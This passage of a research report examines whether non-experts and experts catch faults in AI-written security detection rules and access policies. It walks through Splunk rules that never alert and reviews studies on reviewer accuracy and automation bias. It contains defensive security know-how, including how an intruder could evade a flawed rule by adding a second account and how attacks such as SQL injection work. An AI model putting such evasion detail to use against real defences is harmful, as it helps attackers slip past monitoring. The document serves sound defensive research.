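The AI's voicemail rule flagged six emails, all malicious, and it alone caught five of them, so it scored ½ × (6/6 + 5/6), or about 0.92. The human rule caught about fifty times as many malicious emails but scored 0.83 because of its 40 false alarms. A reviewer who judges a rule by its alerts would likewise overlook the malicious emails it misses. The AI rules also had more explanatory comments than most human rules. Comments that explain what a rule catches may help a reviewer follow its logic, but they don't help the reviewer find the malicious emails it misses.

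Wang and colleagues could measure misses when they tested RulePilot because they staged the attacks themselves. They ran 61 simulated attack tests on a Windows machine, collected about 230,000 log entries, and ran AI-written rules in Splunk to see which entries the rules retrieved. Precision is the share of retrieved entries that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack entries that the rules retrieved. The table gives results for five stages of an attack, both for RulePilot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and for GPT-4o alone.

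| Stage of attack | RulePilot precision | RulePilot recall | GPT-4o alone: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into a system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collecting data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stealing passwords and other credentials | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Exploring the network | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The rules for stolen credentials never raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the relevant entries. One attack can leave many entries, so the rules didn't necessarily miss more than half of the attacks. When a rule misses an attack completely, any automation triggered by its alert won't run.

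Wang and colleagues attributed the lowest recall to requests that lacked detail. One described malware that starts a legitimate program in a suspended state, inserts its own code and lets the program resume. The request didn't say what traces this leaves in the logs, and neither RulePilot nor GPT-4o worked that out well enough to write a good rule. An expert could have added the missing detail, but someone who doesn't know how attackers work would probably give the AI even less information.

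GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may be much better at filling such gaps, so these recall figures are little guide to what today's best tools would miss. However, Bulut and colleagues still found valid syntax with wrong logic in their 2026 tests.

### How human-written policies compare

People also make mistakes when they write policies. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each language's official validator on access policies from 228 public software projects on GitHub. The validators rejected 56% of the Cedar statements, 53% of the Rego policies and 41% of the models in OpenFGA, a language that bases access on relationships such as group membership. Some rejections had harmless causes. In one project, adding a missing configuration file made the policies valid.

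The researchers also had AI models write new policies for the same projects from the code, comments and documentation, without showing them the developers' policies. When a validator rejected a policy, the model received the error message and tried again. Between 99% and 100% of the resulting policies were valid, a higher rate than the developers achieved.

It is harder to tell whether the AI also did better at capturing the intended meaning. Mostofa and colleagues had other AI models write test requests with expected answers, and human reviewers found 93% of a sample of the Cedar tests correct. The AI-written Cedar policies gave the expected answer on 82% to 86.5% of the requests. In 20 projects where all the developers' Cedar policies were valid, the AI's decisions matched the developers' on 84% to 86.5% of requests. Either the AI or the developers could be wrong where they differed, so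 the mismatches don't give an error rate for the developers.

These percentages count individual requests rather than whole policies, so they can't be compared directly with RAISE's much lower 34%. A policy with an independent 85% chance of deciding each request correctly would get ten in a row right only about 20% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but most policies could still have at least one fault even when 85% of requests are decided correctly.

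Human-written detection rules aren't a perfect standard either, as the successful evasions of Sigma rules showed. Bertiger and colleagues estimated how easily attackers could evade the rules in their study and found little difference between the AI's rules and those written by Sublime's experts. They based this estimate on warning signs in the text of each rule, such as exact matches on a web address, not on actual attempts to evade them.

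### What feedback and newer models could change

In RAISE's main test, the models had one attempt and no feedback from the software that checked their policies. Commercial tools often validate a draft before showing it to the user, but that wouldn't have helped Opus 5, because all its policies were already valid. The models would have needed feedback on whether their policies meant what was intended.

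Zhou and colleagues tried such feedback on smaller models that they had trained to write Cedar. One of these, based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, got 46% of the policies right at first. When they told it which checks its policy had failed and gave it examples of requests the policy had decided wrongly, its success rate rose to 74% after one revision and 77% after two. When they told it only that the policy was wrong, the rate rose to 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the feedback rather than the extra attempt. To provide this feedback, an organisation would first have to write and approve the verification plan it came from.

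Training on examples from one organisation can help even more. A smaller trained model solved 8% of test cases for a single invented organisation. After further training on 1,024 verified examples from that organisation, it solved 95%, including combinations of rules it hadn't seen. A large company could perhaps assemble a thousand verified policies, but a hospital writing its first few cannot.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since the ones in RAISE, and better models can make a large difference. Vatsa and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tried to recreate existing policies. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced an equivalent policy 46% of the time, compared with 94% for reasoning models. However, a description of an existing policy probably leaves fewer details unspecified than a ward manager's request, and even a better model won't have the details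 the manager forgot to mention.

The higher the error rate before review, the better the reviewer has to be. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 40% of faulty items and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 34% of policies are faulty, as in the 200-case test, about 26% of the policies this reviewer approves are faulty. If 66% are faulty, as with GPT-6 Astra's valid policies from RAISE, about 56% of the approved policies are faulty. To reduce that share to 5% without rejecting more sound policies, the reviewer would have to catch about 91% of the faulty policies in the first case and 98% in the second.

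## Three published detection rules that were approved and do not work as described

Wang and colleagues gave RulePilot to two groups of people who had never written a detection rule for real use. The first group were computer science students with no security training, who knew the database language SQL but not Splunk's query language. The second group were junior analysts, cybersecurity students interning at a partner company. They had taken courses on log analysis and knew some basic Splunk commands.

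Both groups had to write a Splunk rule from the same description. The rule should alert when somebody adds themselves to a group in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages an organisation's accounts and permissions. Members get their group's permissions, so an intruder who has taken over an ordinary account may try to add it to a more powerful group.

RulePilot cut the students' time from 23 minutes to 3 and the analysts' from 15 to 3. Both groups spent about one of those 3 minutes reviewing the generated rule and changing one field name. A human expert and an AI evaluator then judged whether each rule's logic matched the description. They marked both AI-assisted rules as correct and found faults in both handwritten ones.

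Wang and colleagues show only one task and one rule for each condition, and they don't give the number of participants, so their study can't establish how often non-experts approve faulty rules. But they published the rules, and according to Splunk's documentation, neither AI-assisted rule does what the description asks. This conclusion comes from reading the rules, not running them.

### A rule that never raises an alert

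Suppose that within the hour the rule searches, three people add accounts to Domain Admins, a group whose members control a whole Windows network. Alice adds herself, Bob adds Carol, and Dave adds both himself and Erin. A correct rule raises an alert for Alice and Dave but not for Bob.

The log has one entry for each addition, four in all. In each entry, the field "user" holds the account that joined the group, and "src_user" holds the account that made the change. The students' AI-assisted rule works as follows, with some names shortened and without the columns that don't affect the outcome:

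```
index=wineventlog
| eval self_flag = if(user == src_user, 1, 0)
| stats dc(user) as usercount, values(user) as user
    by signature, Group_Name, src_user
| eval score = if(self_flag == 1 AND usercount == 1, 5, 0)
| where score > 3
```

The first "eval" command compares the two accounts in each entry. As Splunk's *eval* explains, the command calculates a value and stores it in a field. The "if" function returns the first of two values when the test is true and the second otherwise, according to Splunk's *Comparison and Conditional functions*. So far the rule works correctly, giving a flag of 1 to the entries in which Alice and Dave add themselves and 0 to the other two.

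The "stats" command then replaces the log entries with a summary. Splunk's *stats* explains that it returns one row for each distinct combination of the fields after "by", which here are the type of event, the group and the person who made the change. The function "dc" counts the different accounts that each person added. The four entries become three rows:

| src_user | user | usercount |
|---|---|---|
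| Alice | Alice | 1 |
| Bob | Carol | 1 |
| Dave | Dave, Erin | 2 |

The "stats" command drops the flag, because later commands can use only the fields in its summary, according to Splunk's *eventstats*. The rule's next line still requires the flag to equal 1. Splunk treats a missing field as having no value, so this condition isn't true for any row. The condition is one side of an AND, and Splunk's *Predicate expressions* specifies that both sides must be true. Every row therefore gets a score of 0.

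The last line filters for scores above 3. According to Splunk's *where*, the command returns only results for which the expression is true. It is never true here, so the search returns nothing and the rule would never raise an alert, no matter who joined which group.

Splunk doesn't necessarily report an error in such a case. In the Splunk forum thread *How to evaluate if a field is null or not null*, brajaram described a comparison with an empty value that gave the "false" result for every entry. In another thread, a user had spent two days looking at a query without seeing why a field had disappeared. Splunk employee gkanapathy replied that the "stats" command is meant to work this way.

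### A rule that checks the wrong condition

The analysts' AI-assisted rule searches a different index, or store of logs, but calculates the same flag and the same summary. It then leaves the flag out of the score:

```
| eval score = if(usercount == 1, 5, 0)
| where score > 3
```

Alice and Bob each added one account, so both get a score of 5 and trigger alerts. Dave added two accounts, so he gets a score of 0 and triggers no alert. The rule therefore detects people who add exactly one account to a group during the period it searches. IT staff do this whenever they give a new colleague access, so the rule could raise many false alarms. An intruder could avoid it by adding a second account to the same group.

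The graders wrote that this rule accurately models self-addition. They also praised the count of distinct users as a way to avoid false alarms from repeated log entries. The rule compares the two accounts but never uses the result.

Splunk had already published a working rule with the same description. Luxton (2023), in *Windows AD add Self to Group*, uses nearly the same "stats" line, which suggests that the AI model had seen this rule or one like it. But Luxton's rule has an extra line before "stats":

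```
| where user=src_user
```

This filter keeps only the entries in which Alice and Dave add themselves. The count of distinct users is then 1 for both and does not affect the decision. RulePilot replaced the filter with a flag and made the count part of the test. Keeping the flag in the summary would fix the students' rule for Alice but not for Dave, whose count would still be 2. Filtering first, as Luxton did, works for both.

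Luxton's rule also searches only for event 4728, which Windows records when someone joins a certain type of security group. Neither AI-assisted rule is limited to that event. If the logs record removals in the same fields, the analysts' rule could also raise an alert when an administrator removes one person from a group.

Even Luxton's version treated capital and small letters as different, so it would miss Alice if one field in the log had "Alice" and the other had "alice". The current version, on Splunk's *Detection* page for the rule, converts both names to small letters before comparing them.

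### The handwritten rules

The graders also misjudged some of the handwritten work. The analysts' own rule flags entries where someone adds themselves, discards the others and only then uses "stats". It handles all three cases correctly.

| Rule | Alice adds herself | Bob adds Carol | Dave adds himself and Erin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| Students with RulePilot | No alert | No alert | No alert |
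| Analysts with RulePilot | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| Analysts by hand | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| Luxton's rule | Alert | No alert | Alert |

The analysts' handwritten rule is faulty because it covers only two groups, Domain Admins and Administrators, although its description mentions no such limit. The graders instead objected that it relied on standard field names, which might differ in other organisations. The AI-assisted rule uses the same three field names, but the graders raised no objection.

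The students' handwritten rule relied on a guessed field name, and the graders were probably right that it wouldn't work. But the graders also marked a single equals sign as a syntax error, and Splunk accepts either "=" or "==". The students had used their flag inside the "stats" command, before that command discarded it. With the right field name, their rule would also have handled all three cases correctly.

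The graders therefore marked down the rule the analysts wrote without AI, which gets all three cases right, and approved their AI-assisted rule, which gets two of them wrong. A single example doesn't show that people write better rules without AI, but it does show a problem with studies that use an expert's reading as the correct answer, because a non-expert who rejected the AI-assisted rule would have been marked wrong.

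### A single event with two names

Wang and colleagues also print a RulePilot rule with a caption that describes the comparison as expert-reviewed. The rule concerns intruders in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. An intruder who controls one account may create a console password, called a login profile, for a second account and then log in with it. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the first event as "CreateLoginProfile" and the second as "ConsoleLogin".

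The rule collects events of both types and then continues like this, again with shortened names:

```
| stats count by address, eventName, userName, time
| where eventName="CreateLoginProfile" AND eventName="ConsoleLogin"
```

Because "eventName" is one of the fields after "by", each row of the summary has a single event name. The next line keeps a row only if that name is both "CreateLoginProfile" and "ConsoleLogin", which is impossible. In English, "find the profile creations and the logins" means events of either kind, but AND in the rule requires a single row to have both names.

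The next command looks for a profile creation followed within five minutes by a login from the same address. That is a reasonable way to express the request, but the command has no rows left to search.

The experts compared RulePilot's rule with one written by GPT-4o alone, which they criticised for counting events without checking that a login followed the creation of a profile. The criticism is fair, since two ordinary logins by the same user from the same address could trigger GPT-4o's rule. But that rule can raise an alert if its field names match the logs, whereas RulePilot's never can, a fault the paper doesn't mention.

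Splunk's own rule for this attack, on its *Detection* page for AWS login profiles, searches for the two types of event separately, then matches them by source address and by the name of the account that received the password. It takes that name from a different field in each type of event, while RulePilot uses one field for both. Changing AND to OR might therefore not be enough to repair RulePilot's rule.

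### Why running without error looked like success

The graders noted that the students' AI-assisted rule had no syntax errors and had passed a test execution in Splunk. A rule that never detects anything can also meet both conditions, because an empty result is a normal outcome of a search.

RulePilot can also run a draft on real logs and revise it if the results don't fit the goal. As with Elastic's preview, this reveals a missed attack only if the logs contain that attack. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the logs in the user study showed anyone adding themselves to a group.

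The students' experience with SQL may have made the problem harder to notice. A database normally rejects a query that refers to a column that no longer exists. Someone used to that would expect the missing flag to cause an error, and could take a successful run as evidence that all the fields were there.

The experts probably missed the fault for a different reason. Each line of the students' rule looks sensible by itself, and the comparison at the top is the right one. In the full rules, the flag and the score also have names that describe what they are supposed to do, "self_addition_flag" and "anomaly_score". To find the fault, a reader has to follow an entry such as Alice's through every line and keep track of which fields still exist. The graders' comments mostly list parts that the rules contain, such as the comparison, the summary and the score.

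Comparing two rules can also distract from whether either one works. In the main evaluation, Wang and colleagues checked whether a human expert and an AI judge preferred the same rule in each pair, regardless of the scores they gave. They agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But both can prefer the same rule without noticing that neither rule detects the attack.

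### One test event for each fault

One staged event would have exposed the fault in the students' rule. If a student had logged in as a test account and added that account to a group, the log would have contained an entry like Alice's. Even someone who couldn't explain what "stats" does would then have seen that a search returning nothing was wrong.

The AWS rule would have failed a similar test, and the data for it already existed. Splunk's *Aws Createloginprofile* provides a 2021 recording in which one user creates a login profile for another and a login from the same address follows. Anyone with Splunk can load the recording and run a rule on it. Splunk's pages for its own rules list a validity check separately from tests on recorded data. If Splunk hasn't fully tested a rule, it labels the rule experimental and doesn't officially support it, as on its *Detection* page for AWS logins by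 new users.

The faults in the analysts' rule are harder to catch, because the rule would raise an alert for Alice, the obvious case. A tester who tried only that case would have approved the rule. Bob's entry would have exposed the false alarms, but the tester would have had to think of trying a harmless change. To expose the missed attack, the tester would have needed a case like Dave's, in which someone adds another account along with their own.

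## Whether non-experts find the errors when they look for them

The RulePilot rules show that careful readers can approve a rule that never works, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would take an experiment in which people without security expertise review sound and faulty AI-written rules without knowing which are which. There may be no published experiment of this kind. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they had experts grade the finished rules and didn't count the faults that the students and junior analysts caught.

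The best evidence therefore comes from experiments on similar tasks, such as business staff checking AI-written data analyses and developers looking for planted security flaws. None of them used automations.

### Marketing staff paid to find mistakes

For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people in marketing, sales or business development who had no professional experience of programming or data science. All used marketing data at work at least once a month. They read an AI's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company.

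The AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran code for each question, then explained its methods and results in plain English. Participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu edited the explanations where necessary so that they described the code accurately and completely. Real users don't have this protection, and an AI can describe its own code wrongly.

The researchers encouraged participants to be suspicious of the AI's work. Each task carried a highlighted note saying that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. Each participant earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

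Even so, participants didn't consistently catch any of the flaws, and only one person noticed many of them. Virk and Liu called a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead to a bad decision, and all ten participants missed some of these.

One of the more obvious flaws was that the AI tested only a price of $1,000, when the question was how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. Only five of the ten noticed this, although spotting it takes no knowledge of statistics.

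Another answer compared two ways of forecasting sales and recommended the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, so its square root, about 11,600, roughly indicates the typical error. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the company sells, which the explanation didn't include. A marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the method, but a chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

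Participants could criticise technical material, which was involved in nearly three-quarters of the flaws they reported. But they also raised mistaken objections. For example, one manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants. They suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions buried in paragraphs, so they split each answer into separate steps. They also suspected that readers couldn't think of other ways to do the analysis, so for half of each person's tasks they added two alternatives to every step.

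Eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when they saw the steps laid out, but only four of nine did when they saw both steps and alternatives. The alternatives were often technical, and two participants complained about this. On four other tasks, however, people who saw alternatives reported the most flaws, even though the flaws had little to do with the alternatives shown.

These groups are too small to show which format is better. If the alternatives made no difference, a gap at least as large as eight versus four would appear by chance about one time in eight.

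### Why omissions are harder to see

Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. A reader can find the pricing flaw by comparing the price range in the question with the single price in the answer. Another question was why sales peaked suddenly on certain dates. The AI's answer left out holidays, and most participants missed this, although marketing staff know that holidays affect sales. To notice the omission, participants had to think of holidays unprompted while following an unfamiliar kind of argument.

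In another task, the AI had to add variables that might help predict sales. Nobody named any that it had left out, such as one for the delayed effect of advertising.

Developers show a related pattern. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code had two versions, each with one planted security flaw caused by the program not checking what users typed in.

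In one version, the program pasted the user's text directly into a database query. An attacker can exploit this by typing query language instead of an employee number, a well-known attack called SQL injection. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the flaw, compared with only 14 of the 66 (21%) who reviewed the second.

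Both flaws are missing checks, but the first is visible in the code. Many developers have learned to be suspicious of user text inside a database query. An unchecked number looks like any other number, so reviewers have to imagine what a dishonest user might enter.

The researchers then told the reviewers who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. After that, 13 more people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. Still, 45 of the 66 people who reviewed the second version never found the unchecked number. Eight of them said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

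Many faults in AI-written security logic are omissions too. A policy may lack a restriction to one department or a "forbid" rule for psychiatric notes, and the failed-login rule doesn't check for password spraying. A reader could fully understand an accurate explanation of that rule and still not think of password spraying.

### How far data analysis resembles security

Like the ward manager, Virk and Liu's participants knew the business but not the techniques that the AI used. Their results suggest that knowing the business isn't enough, because people don't reliably apply what they know when they have to relate it to an unfamiliar technical explanation. The ward manager knows that some nurses cover two wards at night but might still approve a policy that mentions only one ward.

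Non-experts may not know that an attack exists, a difficulty that the marketing tasks lacked. The participants who forgot about holidays would have recognised the problem if somebody had mentioned it, but a ward manager who has never heard of password spraying would not know to check for it.

In other respects, security rules may be easier to check than data analyses. The nurse policy is five lines long and gives a definite answer for each nurse and record. A data analysis involves many judgements, and some of the flaws Virk and Liu counted were possible improvements rather than plain errors. A reviewer might reasonably accept an analysis that leaves out the delayed effect of advertising, but not a policy that gives access to every patient's record.

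Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and today's leading models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to find, though, because a better model may avoid the obvious ones first.

The study also can't show how often people reject sound work, because all eight answers in the first survey contained at least one known flaw.

### Engineers reading access policies

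*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) reports a test much closer to security, in which 41 software engineers and graduate students audited access policies for AWS. Participants rated their experience with AWS's access system at about 3 out of 5, so they weren't novices. The researchers don't say that an AI wrote the policies, but a reader faces the same problem whoever wrote them.

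One policy contained several narrow permissions and one very broad one. A simplified version with a single narrow permission could look like this:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::reports/*" }

{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::*" }
```

S3, Amazon's file storage, keeps files in containers called buckets. The asterisk stands for any text. The first statement lets people read everything in the "reports" bucket. The second lets them read everything in every bucket, which makes the first irrelevant, although the two differ only by the text "reports/".

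Participants had to list everything the policy allowed and give an example of something it allowed outside the reports bucket. The second request was a strong hint that such access existed. Even so, 12 of the 41 failed to give a correct example, and 16 failed to describe the full extent of the access.

In the other task, participants compared two versions of a policy and said what access the new version added or removed. The versions looked different but allowed the same requests, as when one statement about two folders is split into two statements about one folder each. Only 18 participants correctly answered that the new version added nothing, and only 16 that it removed nothing.

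The comparison task is therefore a rare measure of how people judge a harmless change. If everyone who failed to see that nothing had been added rejected the change, the false-alarm rate would be 56% (23 of 41). Suppose the same people catch 71% of faulty policies, the share who found an example of access outside the reports bucket, and that 34% of policies are faulty before review. About 26% of the policies they approve would then be faulty. The result would be about the same for the earlier hypothetical reviewer, who catches only 40% of faults but rejects just 10% of sound policies. This is only an illustration, because the two tasks measure different things, but it shows that catching most faults does little to improve the approved policies when reviewers also reject most sound ones.

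The participants did much better when they repeated the tasks with a tool that summarised what each policy allowed. All 41 then described the full extent of the access, and 39 saw that the new version of the other policy added nothing. They had already seen each policy once, which probably helped. The researchers estimated that practice could explain roughly half of the improvement.

### What developers and security specialists catch

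The experiments on developers don't show that experts find such faults reliably enough for organisations to simply send them the work. According to Braz and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) found that people who reviewed web applications by hand were not very effective at finding SQL injection vulnerabilities.

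In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two flaws in code that 150 people reviewed. Most of the reviewers were software engineers, and 65% reviewed code every day. One flaw was an error message that revealed sensitive information. The other was the use of MD5, an outdated method of protecting stored passwords that attackers can break quickly.

Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one found the leaking error message and seven found the password flaw. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the error message and 25 found the password flaw. Two other groups received a security checklist as well as this instruction, and did about as well.

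Reviewers missed some errors because they didn't know that what they were looking at was unsafe, and looking harder would not have fixed that. One reviewer, whose checklist covered the password flaw, still passed it and wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

The table compares the main results. The percentages for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because some faults were much easier to find than others.

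| Study | Reviewers | Fault | Help | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | 10 marketing and sales staff | AI tested one price, not a range | Warning, bonus, plain-English account | 50% |
| Virk and Liu | 9 similar staff | Same | Also separate steps | 89% |
| Virk and Liu | 9 similar staff | Same | Also separate steps and alternatives | 44% |
| *Neurosymbolic Characterization* | 41 engineers and students | Policy opens every storage bucket | A question that hinted at the fault | 71% gave an example, 61% described all access |
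| Braz and colleagues (2021) | 80 people, mostly developers | SQL injection | None, then a warning | 65%, rising to 81% |
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | 66 people, mostly developers | Unchecked number | None, then a warning | 21%, rising to 32% |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | 33 people, mostly developers | Leaking error message; weak password protection | None | 3%; 21% |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | 41 people, mostly developers | Same two flaws | Instruction to look for security flaws | 46%; 61% |

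Most of the developers had expertise in only one of the three areas a reviewer needs to understand. They could read the programming language, but they didn't necessarily know how attackers work, and none of them knew the surrounding system, because the researchers had invented it. In both experiments, years of professional experience didn't predict who found the flaws. In the first, developers did better if they regularly thought about vulnerabilities when writing code or if they reviewed code more often. These results weaken the case for approval by any experienced programmer more than the case for approval by a security specialist.

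*Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten people who worked on intrusion detection and had between one year and more than ten years of experience. They judged rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B, an openly available AI model, for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic and raises an alert when traffic matches a rule. Participants also saw a map of the network and a list of its known weaknesses. They judged a rule correct for its network in only 37.5% of cases.

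The four participants with at least three years' experience rejected the rules in 11 of their 16 judgements, or 69%. The overall figure implies that the other six rejected about 58%. Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that skilled reviewers can find problems even in complicated networks, where less skilled reviewers struggle. But the difference is small, and the researchers had no independent test of which rules worked, so the experienced participants may have caught more faults or may have been harder to please.

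The participants' comments are more informative than the totals. One participant noticed that a rule monitored port 22 when the program it was meant to protect used port 2222. Another saw that a rule labelled as detecting password guessing on SSH, a remote login system, monitored Windows file sharing instead. Both errors are mismatches between things a reviewer can see.

Other judgements required more knowledge. In the last scenario, 60% of participants thought the rule was correct. A professor with one year of experience wrote that it "should work fine", while a detection engineer with at least five years' experience didn't think its tracking would work. A test on recorded attacks could have shown who was right, and one of the most experienced participants asked for a feature to run such tests.

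The evidence therefore supports only half of the argument for expert approval. People without the relevant knowledge miss many faults, but nobody has yet counted correct and incorrect decisions on the same AI-written rules to show how much better security specialists would do.

### Whether people check when nobody asks them to

Most participants in these experiments knew their task was to review something. At work, the person who asked for a rule also decides whether to check it.

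*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those developers were writing programs rather than reviewing finished ones, and they used older models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do today.

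Bappy and colleagues interviewed 14 professional developers about security, then watched them use a more recent AI model. But none of the developers mentioned security in their first request to the AI, and only two found security problems that the task description hadn't pointed out.

One of those problems was an access-control fault in a feature the AI had written for editing user profiles. The feature took the user's identity from the request instead of from the login, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. One developer saw this immediately. The other successful developer asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and the AI mentioned one that the developer hadn't considered. The two had entered the profession at different stages in the spread of AI tools, but the researchers found no sign that this difference predicted who would notice a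 problem.

People also check differently depending on the task. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 experienced developers working with AI agents. Nine working in their own field carefully reviewed every change. Three working on something unfamiliar didn't necessarily read the code, though they watched what the agents did and what the programs produced. An experienced developer in an unfamiliar field may therefore review much as a non-expert would, by looking at results, and the results of a detection rule that misses attacks look normal.

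People with technical knowledge also have an advantage when they can't see the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students built small web applications by describing them to an AI and testing the results, without seeing the code. Students who scored higher on a computer science test tended to build better applications (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for writing skill was 0.29. The students who knew more computer science may have done better partly because they noticed more faults during testing, but the researchers scored only the finished applications.

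*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting AI, divided equally between non-developers, novices and professional developers. All three groups tended to agree that the code was useful but often flawed. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it, while the only respondents who said they never checked it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code.

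The respondents described their own habits and may overstate how carefully they check. Their answers also don't measure how many faults the checking finds. But the survey covers work close to security automations, since 52% of the non-developers used AI to write small scripts or automations.

The differences between the groups disappeared once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long and how much people had used AI for coding, and how much they coded without it. People who did more coding without AI checked its code more often, and 46% of the non-developers never coded without AI.

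## Whether warnings, explanations and added effort make reviewers more careful

Some reviewers who miss a fault could have found it by looking harder. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 46% of those who had missed the well-known SQL injection found it after a warning, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number did.

Warnings, bonuses and compulsory pauses can make reviewers more careful but can't make up for missing knowledge. An organisation that wants better reviews therefore needs to know whether its reviewers lack care or knowledge.

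### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias, or excessive reliance on an automated aid, leads to two kinds of error, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice. An analyst who knows that their hospital's log records "failure" might still approve a rule that looks for "failed", because the AI's answer sounded confident. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag. If an AI assistant lists two weaknesses in a policy, a manager may fix those without looking for others.

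In research on people who work with automated equipment, such as pilots, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is ignoring it, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Two years later, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to report and followed recommendations that their other instruments contradicted. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that language models can defer to their tools in a similar way.

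A mistaken approval doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have been unable to judge the rule even without the AI. Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring how well people do without the aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy well below the baseline, so some of them must have given wrong answers where they would otherwise have been right.

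A baseline is harder to find for a ward manager who can't write Cedar. A researcher could ask the manager which nurses should see which records, and later check whether the manager approves a policy that contradicts those answers. Approving it would suggest automation bias or haste, whereas a manager who couldn't answer the questions would lack the knowledge.

### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people spot an AI's wrong answers. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, in separate tasks, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that participants could do better by telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

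On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words, scored 88%. The average barely changed because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations had the same two effects on the law school questions.

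Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on them were easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could discover that the AI made obvious errors and trust it less. Reviewers of security rules rarely get this feedback, since many faulty rules produce no complaints.

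More recent AI models have the same effect on people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer that was either right or wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and links to sources. If giving a different answer from the AI counts as a rejection, the results are hit rates and false-alarm rates:

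| What came with the AI's answer | Rejected when wrong (hit rate) | Rejected when right (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| An explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Links to sources | 32% | 27% |
| Both | 23% | 20% |

Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, which explains why participants who saw only an answer rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Adding an explanation made participants agree with the AI more, so they rejected both right and wrong answers less often. Only the links clearly raised the share of wrong answers that participants rejected, and only to a third.

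The links were real and mostly accurate, but participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%).

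### The cost of checking

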